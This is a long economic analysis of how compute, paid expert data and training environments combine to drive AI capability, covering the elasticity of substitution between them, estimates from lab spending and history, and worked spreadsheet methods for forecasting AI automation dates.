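The total is about $8.3 billion, though the figures come from different dates and include some sales to customers other than AI labs. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* gives a similar estimate of roughly $7 billion a year across all suppliers. He thinks the total could easily grow more than tenfold by 2030. None of these figures separates environments from other data, so they don't show how much labs spend on environments alone.

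Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. If the other suppliers do the same, $8.3 billion of revenue pays for about $5.5 billion of expert time. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that is 55 million hours, or the work of about 27,500 full-time people. Actual pay varies widely, and some contractors earn only about $20 an hour, according to *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* (seanzcai).

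Supplier revenue also excludes the work of labs' own staff. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes how Meta drafted elite engineers to label data in a 6,500-person unit. If 1,000 such engineers spent half their time on data and cost $200 an hour, their work alone would add $200 million a year.

### Whether human data costs more than compute

Zhu and Kang estimated that AI developers spent 3.1 times as much on human data in 2024 as on the compute for their final training runs. They added up the revenue of the main data suppliers, including Scale AI, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, and divided the total by the reported compute cost of six leading models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 2.

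On the figures above, Scale AI and Surge together earned about $2.1 billion that year. A ratio of 3.1 would imply about $670 million for the six training runs, or about $110 million each.

The two totals don't cover the same companies. Google was a Surge customer, and Surge helped train its Gemini models, but no Gemini model is among the six. Developers also trained more than one model each that year. Counting more training runs would lower the ratio.

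The estimate also leaves out capital spending and the compute that labs used for research before the final run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. At that share, human data would cost about 0.31 times as much as all research and development compute. The share varies between developers, and Epoch AI's comparison of three found a higher one at MiniMax, a Chinese lab.

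For a capability production function, the right comparison for spending on human data is spending on final-run compute, because experiment compute belongs in the research production function. If a lab spent 3.1 times as much on human data as on final-run compute, data would make up 76% of the combined total. But a lab can reuse environments across several models, while it pays for compute in every run. If it used each year's data in three final runs of equal cost, the ratio would fall to about 1 and data's share to 51%.

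Zhu and Kang also report that data costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, compared with 1.3-fold for compute. That can't be the growth of the whole market, because an 88-fold rise to $2.1 billion would mean that all the suppliers together earned only $24 million in 2023. Zhu and Kang attribute the figure largely to Mercor, which was growing from almost nothing, and don't expect such growth to continue.

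The two case studies assume a price of about $100 per example. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 examples for reinforcement learning, which would cost $14 million, or 28 times the $500,000 spent on compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 examples, which would cost $60,000, or 167 times its $360 of compute. The $360 clearly excludes pretraining the base model, which would cost far more. The MiniMax-M1 estimate prices every example as if a person had written it, though a lab can also get examples from another AI model.

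The conclusion may still hold for final runs in 2026. Poleg writes in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023. A $7 billion data market equals the cost of 14 runs at $500 million each. But Transformer puts labs' total spending on compute at tens of billions of dollars a year, far more than they spend on outside data.

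*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. Even at very low wages, the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

Paying people to write all of a large language model's training data would be expensive because the model needs so much text. Suppose a writer earns $5 an hour and produces 1,000 words in that time. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens are about a trillion words, which would take about a billion hours to write and cost about $5 billion.

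This is a replacement cost, and labs don't pay it when they train on existing text. Many models also train on many of the same web pages. If 64 models shared a corpus that cost 1,000 times as much as the compute for each model, each model's share would be about 16 times its compute cost. Kandpal and Raffel argue that the people who wrote the text deserve to be paid, and their estimate supports that argument better than it supports a forecast of what labs will spend.

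Labs can't make up for a shortage of ordinary text by paying experts to write more. If experts are paid $100 an hour and write 1,000 words an hour, the data market's entire $7 billion would buy about 90 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what Chinchilla was trained on. The value of expert work therefore has to come from its quality and coverage.

### Expert hours in the production function

Expert hours enter the model through the formula for making environments. For one field of work, let Z be the paid hours in a year and q the average quality of an hour relative to the base year. Let m be the number of usable environments that an hour of base-year quality produces, and δ (delta) the share of old environments that models outgrow each year. The stock of environments R then changes according to

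R next year = (1 − δ)·R + m·q·Z

Demonstrations need a similar formula, with m counting usable examples.

The quality term is necessary because more hours can produce worse data. seanzcai argues that experts' output gets worse the further they are from their real work, especially in fields where good answers are hard to verify. Contractors paid by the hour also learn to pass quality checks without doing the task well. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese model developers now test how much each dataset improves a model and blacklist suppliers whose data is bad.

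The supply of expert hours is also limited. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. He told Transformer that there are only so many top specialists in such attacks to hire, and that building environments too quickly produces "slop".

Economists describe this with an elasticity of supply, ε (epsilon), the percentage by which hours rise when pay rises by one percent:

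Z/Z₀ = (w/w₀)^ε

where w is hourly pay and the subscript 0 marks the base year. Spending is S = w·Z, so substituting for w gives

Z/Z₀ = (S/S₀)^(ε/(1+ε))

The table shows what a tenfold increase in spending buys.

| Elasticity of supply, ε | Increase in hours | Increase in hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 3 | 5.6-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Unlimited supply at current pay | 10-fold | None |

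If the new recruits are also less skilled, effective hours rise by less. If ε is 1 and average quality falls by a fifth, ten times the money buys only 2.5 times the effective hours. The values of ε here are illustrative. The actual value is probably low for prompt-injection specialists and higher for programmers, and it should rise over several years as more people train for the work.

Recording people at their normal jobs might get around the shortage. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI developers would have more than 300 years of experience within four months. Transformer reports that such recordings are likely to be too unstructured for current training methods. But Seanzcai wrote in January 2026 that many top labs had come to prefer raw data because so many of the newer suppliers' environments were poor.

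The difference between wages and chip prices matters more in longer forecasts. Suppose the price of compute halves every two and a half years while hourly pay stays flat. A lab that spends $1 billion on compute and $1 billion on experts wants 16 times as much of both in five years. The compute will cost $4 billion and the experts $16 billion, so the experts' share of spending will rise from 50% to 80%. If the elasticity of expert labor supply (ε) is 2, hourly pay has to quadruple to attract that many hours, and the experts will cost $64 billion, or 94% of the total. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1, the experts' share should rise as compute gets cheaper, though a rising share can have other causes.

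Scarcity also affects the weights in the formula. Normalized CES weights equal spending shares only if a lab can buy another hour of expert labor without raising the wage. If a single buyer has to raise the wage to get more hours, the last hour costs it w·(1 + 1/ε), where w is the wage and ε is the elasticity of labor supply, because it pays the higher wage for every hour. When ε is 1, the last hour costs twice the wage, so a lab that spends equal amounts on experts and compute would have a weight of two thirds on expert labor instead of one half. The correction is smaller when several labs compete for the same people.

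A rise in m, the number of environments per hour, would offset the cost of labor. In the five-year example with flat pay, m would have to rise fourfold for the price of an environment to fall as fast as the price of compute. AI tools are the most likely source of such an increase.

### Whether AI already replaces paid experts

AI has taken over part of the experts' work. At Snorkel AI, experts design scenarios, tasks and grading rubrics, while AI models do much of the checking. Snorkel's chief executive told Reuters (via CNA) that all useful training data will contain some human input for the foreseeable future and will also need automated methods. Snorkel sells both, so his forecast isn't independent evidence.

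Some data can already be produced without human labor. According to Inc. Russia, micro1 is moving toward automatically generated data, such as descriptions of videos. It can sell some of its data to several customers, at gross margins of 80% to 90%. 虎嗅网 relays claims that some experts put their names on synthetic data. If that is common, supplier records overstate the hours experts worked.

Mercor's accounts are harder to interpret. Its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and 茄子 reports that the company expects 56% by 2030. So the share of revenue that goes to contractors is falling, which could mean that AI is doing more of the work or that Mercor is charging more for it. Mercor also spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), but salaries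 don't normally include contractor pay.

Even so, total pay to Mercor's contractors has risen steeply. In 2025, a 27% margin on $360 million in revenue left about $22 million a month for contractors. In the first half of 2026, they received two thirds of revenue, or about $68 million a month. If the claim of $250 million in monthly sales is right and the margin hasn't changed, they now receive about $167 million a month, more than seven times the 2025 average. Mercor may have taken some of this business from competitors, but several of them have also grown quickly.

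So far, AI seems to be raising the output of each expert hour without reducing the demand for hours. Meta put its own engineers on labeling even though it had AI models available for the job, which supports this. This could change quickly in fields like coding, where a program can check the work, while fields that depend on an expert's judgment should take longer.

### The human-quality ceiling

A lab can pay the best lawyer in the world to demonstrate her work, but the resulting data will be no better than what she can produce. Forethought calls this limit the human-quality ceiling, meaning the highest quality of data that labs can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Filtering text, hiring experts and turning existing software into coding environments all rely on existing work or expertise. Getting past the ceiling requires constructing data better than any available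 example.

The ceiling affects some kinds of expert work sooner than others. A model that only imitates demonstrations has no examples better than the expert's own work. An expert may still recognize a better answer than she could write, so her preference judgments and rubrics can help a model somewhat beyond her level. Environments can take the model further, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Forethought points out that human experts already build environments that produce better data than people could write.

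Simpler coding tasks may already be near the limit. In January 2026, seanzcai wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve, on its first attempt, most coding tasks of the kind that contractors write. These contractors weren't the best programmers, so the example shows a limit on ordinary paid work more than on human expertise.

Beyond the ceiling, compute replaces expert hours as the main input to new data. Developers can have an AI model reason at length about a problem, then train its successor to reach the same answer faster. Forethought expects better data to be harder to produce this way, which would slow AI progress once but not stop it from accelerating later. But it notes that data in many fields has already been approaching the ceiling. If progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

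A modeler can represent the change by capping q for demonstrations and adding a second source of environments:

R next year = (1 − δ)·R + m·q·Z + n·G

G is the compute that AI models use to make environments, and n is the number of usable environments per unit of that compute. Harder tasks should lower n, and better methods should raise it. Compute counted in G shouldn't also be counted as training compute.

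Above the ceiling set by the best human work, the price of data follows the price of compute again. Suppose a demonstration above that ceiling takes $10,000 of compute today. If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, the same demonstration will cost $2,500 in five years, even without better methods. A human expert's demonstration will cost at least as much as it does now if her pay doesn't fall and the work takes as long.

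## Estimating substitution from prices, spending and history

When compute gets cheaper and expert time doesn't, the way a lab divides its budget between them shows how well it thinks one can replace the other. A modeler can therefore estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, from prices and spending, without measuring capability.

### The spending condition

Take the two-input CES function with compute K, data D and a weight of a on compute, and let p_K and p_D be the prices of a unit of each. A lab that wants a given level of capability at the lowest cost buys both inputs until the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount. The ratio of their marginal products then equals the ratio of their prices:

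[a/(1−a)]·(K/D)^(ρ−1) = p_K/p_D

Since ρ − 1 = −1/σ, solving for K/D and multiplying by p_K/p_D gives the ratio of spending on compute to spending on data:

(p_K·K)/(p_D·D) = [a/(1−a)]^σ · (p_K/p_D)^(1−σ)

The table shows what a cost-minimizing lab does when the price of compute falls fourfold relative to the price of data.

| σ | Compute per unit of data | Spending on compute relative to data |
|---|---|---|
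| 0 | No change | Falls to a quarter |
| 0.5 | Doubles | Halves |
| 1 | Rises 4-fold | No change |
| 2 | Rises 16-fold | Rises 4-fold |

Cheaper compute therefore reduces compute's share of the budget if the inputs are complements and raises it if they are substitutes. With figures for two years, σ = 1 − Δln(spending ratio) / Δln(relative price), where Δ is the change between the two years. This works only if prices alone changed the lab's mix of inputs, which is hard to establish for AI labs.

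### A worked case from AI research

Nobody has published such an estimate for compute and training data. The closest is Whitfill and Wu's (2025) estimate for the research production function, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They asked whether a large increase in AI researchers could keep improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, which is much easier if research labor and research compute are substitutes.

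Let H be a lab's headcount, w the wage, K the lab's research compute and r the price of compute. Taking logarithms of the cost-minimizing condition gives a straight line with slope σ:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/r)

Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each firm had its own constant, so a firm's consistently high or low compute per person didn't affect the slope.

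Much of the data is guesswork. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, and these include product and operations staff. They took average pay from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and used job postings and salary websites for the rest. They priced compute at the rental rate for the chips each firm probably used. The data on research compute is the weakest. According to a press report, OpenAI spent one third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every firm in every year.

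The estimated σ was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then measured research compute in frontier-size experiments, because labs may need bigger experiments to learn anything useful about bigger models. They divided each firm's research compute by the compute of its training runs to get the number of these experiments it could run. This gave an estimated σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the Leontief case in which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

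### Why the unit reverses the answer

Suppose that over some years wages stay flat and the price of compute falls tenfold. Suppose also that a lab's headcount grows tenfold, while its research compute and the compute in its largest training run each grow 1,000-fold.

| Unit of research compute | Price relative to wages | Quantity per researcher | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Falls to a tenth | Rises 100-fold | 2 |
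| Frontier-size experiments | Rises 100-fold | Falls to a tenth | 0.5 |

The lab's spending on research compute has risen 100-fold and its wage bill tenfold, so compute now takes a larger share of the budget. If compute got cheaper over that period, the larger share implies that the lab substituted toward it. If experiments got more expensive, the same accounts imply that the lab found them hard to do without.

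Labs can often learn from an experiment at a thousandth of frontier size. If that fraction stays the same over time, it changes only the constant in the regression. If labs have learned to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, the number of useful experiments has grown, and the price of each has risen less than the table would imply.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if FLOP were the right unit, adding training compute to the first regression shouldn't change the coefficient on prices, but it moved from 2.58 to −0.10. This is weaker evidence against the first version than it seems, because they set research compute at a third of training compute, which puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. If headcount had simply followed training compute, training compute would have explained everything in that regression and the estimated σ would have been near zero, however willing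 the labs were to substitute. For the same reason, the very good fit (an R² of 0.98) isn't reassuring.

In theory, the coefficient on training compute in the second regression should equal 1−σ, so the two coefficients should add up to one, which can be checked. Whitfill and Wu took σ from the price coefficient without imposing this constraint. They also warn that the frontier-experiment estimate could be badly wrong, because fixing the ratio at one third amounts to assuming the number of such experiments never changed.

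Their robustness tests are below. The parentheses hold standard errors, which allow for errors in the data in every row except the last.

| Sample or method | σ with compute in FLOP | σ with compute in frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
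| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu's description of the results as qualitatively similar in all cases fits only the right-hand column. In the other column, a new way of calculating the price of compute lowers σ to 0.89, which is on the complements side of one, and the estimate for 2020 onward is too imprecise to rule out Cobb-Douglas.

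Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. In a shorter note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham say the evidence for any particular bottleneck, including data and experiments, isn't overwhelming. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still cites the findings for the possibility that experiment compute strongly complements research labor.

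### What else could move the estimate

Four firms don't provide much independent evidence, especially since they all rent similar chips at similar prices. Nearly all the variation in relative prices comes from one downward trend in the price of compute. Anything else that trended between 2014 and 2024, such as a growing belief that scaling up improves models, could also have raised compute per researcher, and that increase would look like substitution.

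Wages also track quality. If a lab pays twice as much for a researcher who does twice the work, the price of research labor hasn't changed, but the data show a doubling. Let δ be the share of the rise in relative wages (in logarithms) that reflects better researchers. The regression then gives

estimated σ − 1 = (σ − 1)·(1 − δ)

With δ at one half, a true σ of 0.5 appears as 0.75, and a true σ of 2 appears as 1.5.

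Unobserved efficiency has the opposite effect. If better algorithms let each FLOP do more experimental work, the effective price of compute falls faster than the rental price. Let d be the growth of efficiency relative to the growth of w/r, again in logarithms. Then

estimated σ − 1 = (σ − 1)·(1 + d)

If efficiency grows three times as fast as relative wages, an estimate of 2.58 implies a true σ of only about 1.4. The correction has to cover quantities as well as prices, since the lab also has more effective compute than its FLOP count shows. Adjusting only the price would give 0.65 and wrongly imply that the inputs are complements. No correction is needed when compute is measured in frontier-size experiments, provided that efficiency improves equally for experiments and training runs, because the efficiency gains then cancel out.

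Chip shortages make inputs look more complementary than they are. Suppose σ is 1 and the relative price of compute falls fourfold. The lab wants four times as much compute per researcher, but suppliers can deliver only twice as much, so the regression gives an estimate of 0.5 for σ. The rental price understates what another chip is worth to a lab that can't get one, and the spending condition fails because the lab can't freely choose how much compute to buy.

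Economists usually deal with such problems by finding an instrument, something that shifts relative prices without affecting the lab's choice in any other way. Whitfill and Wu used the general level of skilled wages near each lab. This helps if a lab's pay rises because its whole city got more expensive, but less if local wages and the size of training runs rose together for a decade. The instrument is also weak in the frontier-experiment version, where its first-stage F-statistic, which measures how well it predicts relative prices, is 9.9, just under the usual rule of thumb of 10.

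Newer spending data casts doubt on the one-third ratio. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared reported research and development budgets with the estimated cost of released models. Final training runs took 9.6% of the compute budget at OpenAI, and 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese labs. OpenAI's other research and development compute therefore cost about nine times as much as its final runs. The press report probably counted much of that spending as training.

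An error of that size doesn't bias the estimate of σ if it stays the same over time, because it only shifts the constant. Differences between firms don't bias it either, since each firm has its own constant. But if the ratio rose as compute got cheaper, the FLOP-based estimate of σ is wrong. Data on three companies, each observed for about a year, are too limited to tell whether it rose.

Extending the sample past 2024 won't be simple because Whitfill and Wu assumed that only people did research. They consider this assumption very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month in October 2026. Labs now use some of their compute to do researchers' work, so a new estimate would have to count that compute as labor.

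### Checking σ against history

Another approach is to work out what a low σ implies about the past. Davidson does this in his Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, which replies to an argument that takes σ from manufacturing. That value is about 0.7 (ρ = −0.4). If the inputs have equal weights, it implies that unlimited research labor could speed up AI software progress only about sixfold on today's chips.

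Davidson finds that limit hard to believe, because a lab with unlimited cognitive labor could design better experiments, end failing ones early, run more of them at small scale and optimize all the software it uses. He thinks a maximum speed-up below 10-fold is implausible and one below 30-fold fairly implausible, which leaves ρ between −0.2 and 0, or σ between 0.83 and 1.

Davidson also argues from the historical record. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If those experiments were a strict bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he says it didn't.

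The CES formula gives a more general version of this test. Suppose, for illustration, that research compute grew 10,000-fold and research labor 30-fold over a decade, and that both inputs mattered equally at the start. The table shows how much a 1% increase in the more plentiful input would add to research output at the end of the decade. That input is compute except in the last column, where the number of frontier-size experiments stays constant and labor is more plentiful.

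| σ | 1% more compute, measured in FLOP | 1% more labor, with experiments constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| 0.71 | 0.09% | 0.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.34% | 0.41% |

With compute measured in FLOP, a σ of 0.5 implies that labs now gain practically nothing from more research compute, yet they spend billions of dollars a year on it. Assuming instead that compute and researchers are equally important today doesn't help, because it implies that researchers were practically worthless ten years ago. Measuring compute in frontier-size experiments makes a σ of about 0.7 much easier to reconcile with labs still competing for researchers, but it helps less with a σ of 0.5.

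One good objection to Davidson's use of the record is that the number of experiments the world can run can fall without falling for any one lab. A lab that uses as much compute on experiments as on its final run can run 100 experiments at 1% of that run's size, however large the run becomes. On Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI's other research and development compute in 2024 would have been enough for about 900 such experiments.

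Steady progress does not rule out a bottleneck either. Research labor grew over the same period and could have offset some of the shortage. Some of the measured progress came from better data, and some from running the same algorithms at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach's estimate that pretraining efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Estimates of progress are also so uncertain that a moderate slowdown could easily go unnoticed.

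The argument about maximum speed rests on judgment, and Davidson concedes that a skeptic could accept a low limit. He argues more convincingly that manufacturing estimates are weak evidence either way. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, whereas a forecast of automated research involves a change of several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than improving their quality. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one, and their median answer was six times.

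Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. Davidson cites the economist Charles Jones's explanation that firms need time to invent production methods suited to a new mix of inputs. A lab that suddenly runs short of environments might be stuck for months and then find a training method that needs fewer of them. A forecast of the next year should therefore use a lower σ than a forecast of the next decade.

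### Applying the methods to data and environments

The spending condition carries over directly, but small errors in prices can ruin the estimate. Suppose a lab's spending on compute falls from five times its spending on environments to four times, while the price of compute relative to an environment falls by 40%. The formula gives

σ = 1 − ln(0.8)/ln(0.6) = 0.56

If each new environment is as useful as 1.5 old ones, the relative price of compute has fallen by only 10%, and the same formula gives a σ of −1.1, which is impossible. The lab must have changed its spending for some other reason, such as discovering that reinforcement learning works better than it had thought, which would raise the weight on environments. We can't distinguish a new weight from a low σ using spending data from a period when labs were just starting to buy environments.

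The choice of unit could reverse the result here as well. Environments of fixed difficulty may be getting cheaper as AI models learn to build them, while environments hard enough to teach the latest model anything may be getting more expensive. A modeler who counts every environment and one who counts only the useful ones could find opposite signs for the change in relative price, as Whitfill and Wu did for compute and experiments.

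A lab can also keep using an environment after buying it, whereas it uses up compute as it buys it. The formula should therefore use the cost of using an environment for a year, including the value it loses as models outgrow it. If an environment costs $1,000, models outgrow half of all environments each year, and capital costs 10% a year, then a year's use costs about $600.

Differences between fields within one lab may be a better source of variation. If automatic generation makes coding environments cheaper while legal ones still cost the same, the modeler can compare how the lab changes its reinforcement-learning compute per environment in each field. Anything that affects both fields equally, such as a chip shortage or a better training algorithm, cancels out in the comparison.

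The historical check works for data if compute has grown much faster than data. If the ratio of compute to data rose 100-fold and more compute still helped a lot, a σ of 0.5 is hard to defend. For pretraining text, though, the modeler has to account for the ratio that labs would have chosen even with plenty of text. Under the Chinchilla law, the best amount of text grows only about tenfold when compute grows 100-fold, so text can lag behind compute without being scarce.

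Experiments would avoid most of these problems. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly assigned budgets of labor and experiment compute. They suggest using AI labor instead of people to make the trial cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

The survey answers would determine σ in principle. Under constant returns, let g₁ and g₂ be the factors by which output rises when one input doubles alone. A CES function requires

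g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ = 1 + 2^ρ

With equal weights, doubling one input raises output 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold if it is 1 and 1.46-fold if it is 2. No manager can judge progress finely enough to tell these apart. Asking about a tenfold increase in each input separately would work better, because output would then rise 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold or 4.3-fold, respectively.

For training inputs, a lab can measure substitution with a trial instead of a survey. It would train small models on a random tenth of its environments, with full or reduced compute, and compare the results. Each training run ends with a score, so the lab wouldn't have to wait months to judge the outcome, as it would with a research team's progress.

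### What laboratories would have to publish

Company accounts don't currently list spending on data separately. Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's projections to break down the company's 2025 expenses. Of about $9.7 billion in total, $4.1 billion went to compute for research and training and $2.7 billion to compute for serving customers. The remaining $2.9 billion presumably covers staff, data and everything else.

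Most of the detailed figures for other labs are public because stock exchanges required the labs to disclose them. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research and development compute when they went public in January 2026, and Denain and Wu hope that future listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic will provide more figures.

Spending totals alone can't identify the elasticity of substitution, σ. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If spending on data grows at about the same rate, as Millidge guesses, the ratio of compute to data spending stays roughly constant. With compute prices falling, a constant ratio is consistent with a σ of 1, but also with a σ of 0.5 if the weight on compute is growing.

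Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish their spending on data, the training compute of recent models including post-training, and research budgets divided among staff, experiments and inference. They add that labs should build their own price index, since no existing one suits a budget in which compute prices fall quickly and wages don't. Estimating σ for training inputs would also require, for each year and field:

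- the number of environments the lab used in training, and how many remained useful at the end
- the average price of a new environment at a fixed level of difficulty
- the reinforcement-learning compute spent on them
- any periods when the lab couldn't buy as many chips or expert hours as it wanted

Labs could publish growth rates instead of levels, because σ depends only on changes. That would reveal less to competitors. Data suppliers could provide some of the missing data by reporting average prices by field.

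### The case for fewer parameters

With so little evidence, adding inputs to a forecast can make it worse. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), Thomas Kwa uses eight parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. He objects that one parameter in the larger model, which determines whether the length of tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

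Kwa's model fits in two equations:

S′ = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = logistic(v·ln(CS/E))

S is software efficiency and S′ is its rate of improvement. L is human labor, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI automates. E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half, and v determines how quickly f rises. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labor and compute, and β measures how much harder further improvements get. People work only on tasks that AI can't do, so automating 90% of tasks puts ten times as many people on each remaining task.

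This small model assumes that tasks can't replace one another at all (σ = 0) and that labor and compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function (σ = 1). The AI Futures Model uses a ρ of about −0.15 for labor and compute, or a σ of 0.87. Kwa argues that this difference hardly matters, because the ratio of effective labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the forecast and stays close to its starting value in runs that reach 99% automation around 2034.

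That holds for values of σ near one. The table shows how much research output increases when only labor grows, assuming labor has a weight of a quarter, roughly the middle of Kwa's range.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.87 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If σ could be as low as 0.5, leaving it out omits a large source of uncertainty. The ratio of training compute to environments could also change by more than 100-fold, in which case Kwa's reason for ignoring σ wouldn't apply.

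In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the median date of 99% automation depends mostly on β and on how much extra efficiency it takes to automate more tasks. The other parameters have modest effects, so a modeler's effort is better spent on those two. Kwa would like to test the model on data from before 2026 but doubts that he can, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

Such a test is possible for training inputs because labs and academics have trained many models with different mixes of compute and data. The modeler fits a one-number formula and a two-input formula to some of the runs, uses both to predict the others, and keeps the extra input if it reduces the error. The held-out runs should have input ratios outside the range used for fitting. Otherwise, the modeler will end up keeping the simpler formula by default.

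The noisier the capability measure, the further the ratio of inputs has to move to reveal how substitutable they are. For example, Cobb-Douglas and a CES with σ = 0.5, both with equal weights, make similar predictions when compute grows fourfold and data doesn't grow. At 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in effective compute, the predictions differ by about 1.5 points, or between five and six weeks of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Benchmark noise could easily hide that difference. If compute grows 100-fold instead, the predictions differ by about 10.5 points, or nine months of progress.

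An input that fails this test can still matter, because past runs may never have been short of it. A forecaster who expects the ratio of compute to environments to rise 100-fold by 2030 should leave environments out of the model only if including them barely changes the forecast dates across several values of σ.

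## Computing how automation dates change

A forecaster can use a spreadsheet to calculate how much treating inputs separately changes automation dates. The main difference from a one-number forecast is how the forecaster defines the point at which automation arrives.

### A threshold with several inputs

In a one-number model, AI can do a task once effective compute reaches some level X. With two inputs, AI can do the task once

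Y(K, D) ≥ θ

where K is compute, D is data (including environments) and θ is the capability that the task requires. All are relative to a base year. Many combinations of compute and data satisfy this condition, so the threshold is a curve instead of a single number. The table gives some points on that curve for θ = 1,000, with σ = 0.5 and equal weights.

| Compute | Data needed |
|---|---|
| 600 | 3,000 |
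| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 526 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 |

A lab with less than 500 times the base year's data can't reach this threshold with any amount of compute.

The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a base year and set every input to 1 in that year. If data is a separate input, remove its contribution from the efficiency factor.
2. Set the weights from the base year's spending shares, and choose several values of σ to try.
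3. Set θ for each milestone, measured in multiples of base-year capability.
4. Project each input separately, including any slowdown you expect.
5. Calculate Y for each year and find when it first reaches θ.
6. Compare the dates across values of σ, and with the date you would get if compute alone counted.

The same substitution works in the automation rule of *GATE*. Y replaces effective compute, and the rest of the rule stays the same.

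### A worked example

Suppose compute grows 4-fold a year and data 2-fold, with equal weights, and AI progress affects neither rate. After t years, K = 4^t and D = 2^t. With σ = 0.5, capability has risen 1,000-fold when

½·4^(−t) + ½·2^(−t) = 1/1,000

Since 4^(−t) is the square of 2^(−t), this is a quadratic equation in 2^(−t). Its positive solution is 2^(−t) = 0.001996, so t is 8.97 years. Most other growth rates need a numerical solver, which any spreadsheet has.

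| What determines capability | Years to a 10-fold rise | Years to a 1,000-fold rise | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 1.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 2.2 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| σ = 0.75 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| σ = 0.5 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| Leontief (σ = 0) | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.6 |

Lowering σ from 1 (Cobb-Douglas) to 0.5 delays the 10-fold rise by four months and the 1,000-fold rise by more than two years. The inputs start in balance, but the ratio of compute to data then doubles every year, so the data shortage is much worse by the later milestone.

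By then, at σ = 0.5, additional compute makes almost no difference. Unlimited compute would bring the 1,000-fold rise forward by about one day, whereas increasing data growth from 2-fold to 2.5-fold a year would bring it forward by about two years. If data had a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the 1,000-fold rise would take 8.0 years instead of 9.0.

### When data grows faster than compute

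In some fields, data could grow faster than compute. The largest public collection of coding tasks grew about 400-fold between 2025 and 2026, though many of those tasks may be unusable.

Suppose the two growth rates are swapped, so that data grows 4-fold a year and compute 2-fold. With equal weights, every two-input date stays the same. But the compute-only date for a 1,000-fold rise moves from 5.0 years to 10.0, so it is now too late instead of too early.

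| Formula | Compute-only date too early by (data grows slower) | Compute-only date too late by (data grows faster) |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
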